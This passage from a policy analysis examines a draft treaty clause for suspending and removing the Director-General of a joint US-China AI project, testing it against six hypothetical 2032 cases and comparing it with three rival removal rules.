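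In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would have to agree on every council decision, so either could block the Director-General's removal. The model article would instead let either country suspend the Director-General for 30 days with the inspector's support. Scher's plan already contains a similar rule. The Director-General can tighten or loosen the limits on AI training in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

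As proposed earlier, either power could remove the Director-General after a finding by a panel that both had accepted in advance. Both powers would also have to approve the inspector. The acting head should come from a third country, so that neither power could install its own candidate by making an accusation.

One power might still suspend the Director-General whenever an awkward inspection was due. Limiting each power to one unsuccessful suspension a year would help. This plan would also limit the damage, because monitored training runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whoever is Director-General.

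### Six cases

Each case begins on 1 March 2032, with Moreau as director and, unless stated otherwise, twelve equal members.

#### A main funder wants an independent director out

Moreau refuses to release a model because the safety tests are inconclusive, and the largest contributor files a complaint. The inspector must reject the complaint by 11 March, since an honest judgment about risk is not a ground for removal. No group of members can suspend her without the inspector. She keeps her job, and the model stays unreleased unless a majority of the board openly takes over the decision.

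The contributor can still punish the project. NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) reports an American campaign against the International Criminal Court. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said he would press member states to leave the court and would sanction organizations that work with it. The United States is not a member of the court, but a country that paid for half of an AI project could do more damage by leaving. The draft article protects Moreau from dismissal, but it does not replace the lost funding, and she might resign to save the project.

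#### The evidence of misconduct is contested

An engineer reports that Moreau told him to delete a failed safety test. She replies that the test was faulty and that she kept the original, but nobody can find it. The inspector and four members suspend her on 4 March. The board must confirm the suspension by 11 March, and the panel must rule by 3 May. Any removal vote must take place by 17 May, 77 days after the report.

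If the panel finds both accounts equally likely, Moreau returns to work, because a finding against her requires more than an even chance that the accusation is true. Under this standard, some guilty directors would get their jobs back, and an innocent director could lose hers if the evidence against her were slightly stronger and seven governments accepted it.

Arguments about motive would probably take up much of the hearing. Khan's lawyers attributed the allegations to his pursuit of warrants for Israeli leaders, while Israel's ambassador to the UN, quoted by NPR, said Khan had sought a warrant to distract from the allegations. Neither theory shows what happened between Khan and the complainant. The panel should consider a motive only if it affects whether a witness is credible.

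Sixty days is also too short for some cases. It may be enough time to examine computer logs, but the outside investigation of Khan took 13 months from the Assembly president's request to the final report. For harassment and similar misconduct, the panel might need six months. A suspension could not last that long, so the director might return to work while the case continued, with somebody else supervising the complainant.

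#### The director ignores a pause order

At nine in the morning, four members order Moreau to stop a training run by ten. At five past ten, the data centre's records show that it is still running. The four members and the inspector suspend her without waiting for a meeting, and her access ends within minutes. The acting director stops the run. If the staff at the site refuse to help, the members can use the shutdown controls.

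The panel would have the order, proof that Moreau received it and the records of the run, so it could probably rule within three weeks. The members could remove her by early April. She may argue that the order was unlawful, but she had to obey it first.

Four hostile governments could try to arrange this result by ordering something impossible. The inspector should then refuse to sign, because the article requires the director to obey only orders that he or she can carry out.

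#### The director is incapacitated

Moreau has a severe stroke. Once two doctors certify that she cannot work, the first available person on the approved list takes over, probably the same day. Nobody has to accuse or suspend her. If the doctors think she is unlikely to recover within six months, the panel can make a finding and seven members can end her appointment in May, and she keeps her pension. If she recovers before then, she goes back to work.

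A gradual mental decline that the director denied would be harder to handle. The inspector and four members could suspend her while doctors examined her, but she might refuse the examination. The annex should let the panel order one and treat an unexplained refusal as evidence.

#### The member with the blocking share protects the director

Moreau has secretly given American officials access to a model. The United States wants to keep her, and if the treaty counts only shares, its 52 percent is enough to do so. If the article counts members, the inspector and four countries other than the United States can suspend her on the day they find out. If the panel then finds that she gave the access, seven of the other eleven countries can remove her within 74 days of the suspension. If the panel also finds that the American government took part, the United States loses its vote and only six countries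 are needed.

Even a lawful removal might fail in practice, because the American government could keep Moreau in charge of the computers on its territory. The other members could refuse to unlock stored models and try to shut down the American sites, but the project might split in two. The article would at least make clear who the lawful director was.

#### The suspension is a false alarm

At two in the morning, the logs show somebody using Moreau's credentials to copy model weights to an unknown address. The inspector and four members suspend her within the hour. On 5 March the inspector finds that the copy was an automatic backup to a new server, and ends the suspension. Moreau has missed four days of work but lost no pay, and the project has postponed any new deployments.

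Members should expect some suspensions to be false alarms. If the chance of danger were just above one in ten every time they suspended a director, nearly nine suspensions in ten would be false alarms. The real proportion would be lower, because the evidence would often be stronger than the minimum. After each false alarm, the inspector should publish a statement clearing the director, so that the suspension does not become a disgrace.

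### Three rival rules

The first alternative to the draft clause is a treaty with no removal clause. The second allows removal at will by a simple majority of the votes cast, as at the IMF. The third lets a court alone decide whether to remove the director, at a member's request and without any vote by governments.

The International Criminal Court uses a version of the third rule for its Registrar, who runs its administration. According to the University of Minnesota's copy of the statute, an absolute majority of the judges, ten of the 18, can remove the Registrar. But the same judges elect the Registrar, who works under the court's president, so they act partly as an employer. An AI project has no judges and would have to create a court or use an existing one.

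The table compares each rival with the model article in the six cases.

| Case | Silence | At will | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder wants her out | Worse: members may oust her and pay compensation later | Worse: she goes once the funder has the votes | About the same |
| Evidence is contested | Worse: no agreed way to settle the facts | **Better if she is guilty:** she can be out within days | **Better:** judges have more time to test the evidence |
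| Ignored pause order | Worse: no clear power to suspend her | **Better after the first day:** removal is final sooner | Worse, unless a judge can act within the hour |
| Incapacity | Worse: the power to replace her is uncertain | **Better:** a permanent successor can start sooner | Worse: slower, with little benefit |
| Protected director | Worse: her protector can deny that any power exists | Worse if votes follow shares; quicker if they do not | **Better:** no government can block the decision |
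| False alarm | **Better:** nobody has a clear power to suspend her | Worse: members may dismiss her before finding the mistake | **Better:** a judge would probably ask for more evidence |

A charter with no removal clause does better only in the false alarm, because the members would have had no clear power to suspend Moreau. They would also have lacked that power if the weights really had been stolen.

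Removal at will compares better with the model article than the case of the hostile funder suggests. It works better when the members already agree that the director has to go, because they can skip the panel. It would also let them replace a careless director who had broken no rule, which the model article would not. If the members trusted one another and their director could do little harm in a week, removal at will might well be the better rule.

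A court's main advantage is that governments cannot vote to keep a director whom judges have found guilty. The model article could do the same for the gravest acts by making removal automatic when the panel finds that the director ignored a pause order or secretly built a system loyal to one country. Governments may resist giving three people that much power, although the members would have approved the roster.

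### Choices that depend on values

Some parts of the article can be justified with little argument about values. A suspension should have an expiry date, the treaty should define its majorities, and a single record should show who the director is. Governments benefit from these rules whether they expect to support or oppose a future director.

The number of votes that removal should require depends on how harmful the members think it is to oust a sound director compared with keeping a dangerous one. Under the voting model's assumptions, seven votes is right if ousting a sound director is between one and about five times as harmful, and eight is right if it is between five and 30 times as harmful. Evidence can improve the estimates of harm, but it cannot settle how much weight to give the independence of future directors.

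Members also have to decide whether they should be able to dismiss a director simply because they no longer trust her. The model article does not allow this, which will seem strange to anyone who thinks the project belongs to its governments. It assumes that people outside those governments also have an interest in a director who can refuse a dangerous release, and it puts that interest first.

Counting members instead of shares gives the country that pays half the costs the same vote as each smaller country. That may be unfair to it, but people in the smaller countries have as much to lose from a disaster as anyone else.

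The ban on reinstatement is the hardest choice to defend to a removed director. Moreau could prove that the panel was wrong and still not get her job back. The article allows that injustice so that two people never have a claim to command the same AI systems. Members who put more weight on fairness to the director could change the article to let her return if no successor had yet taken office.
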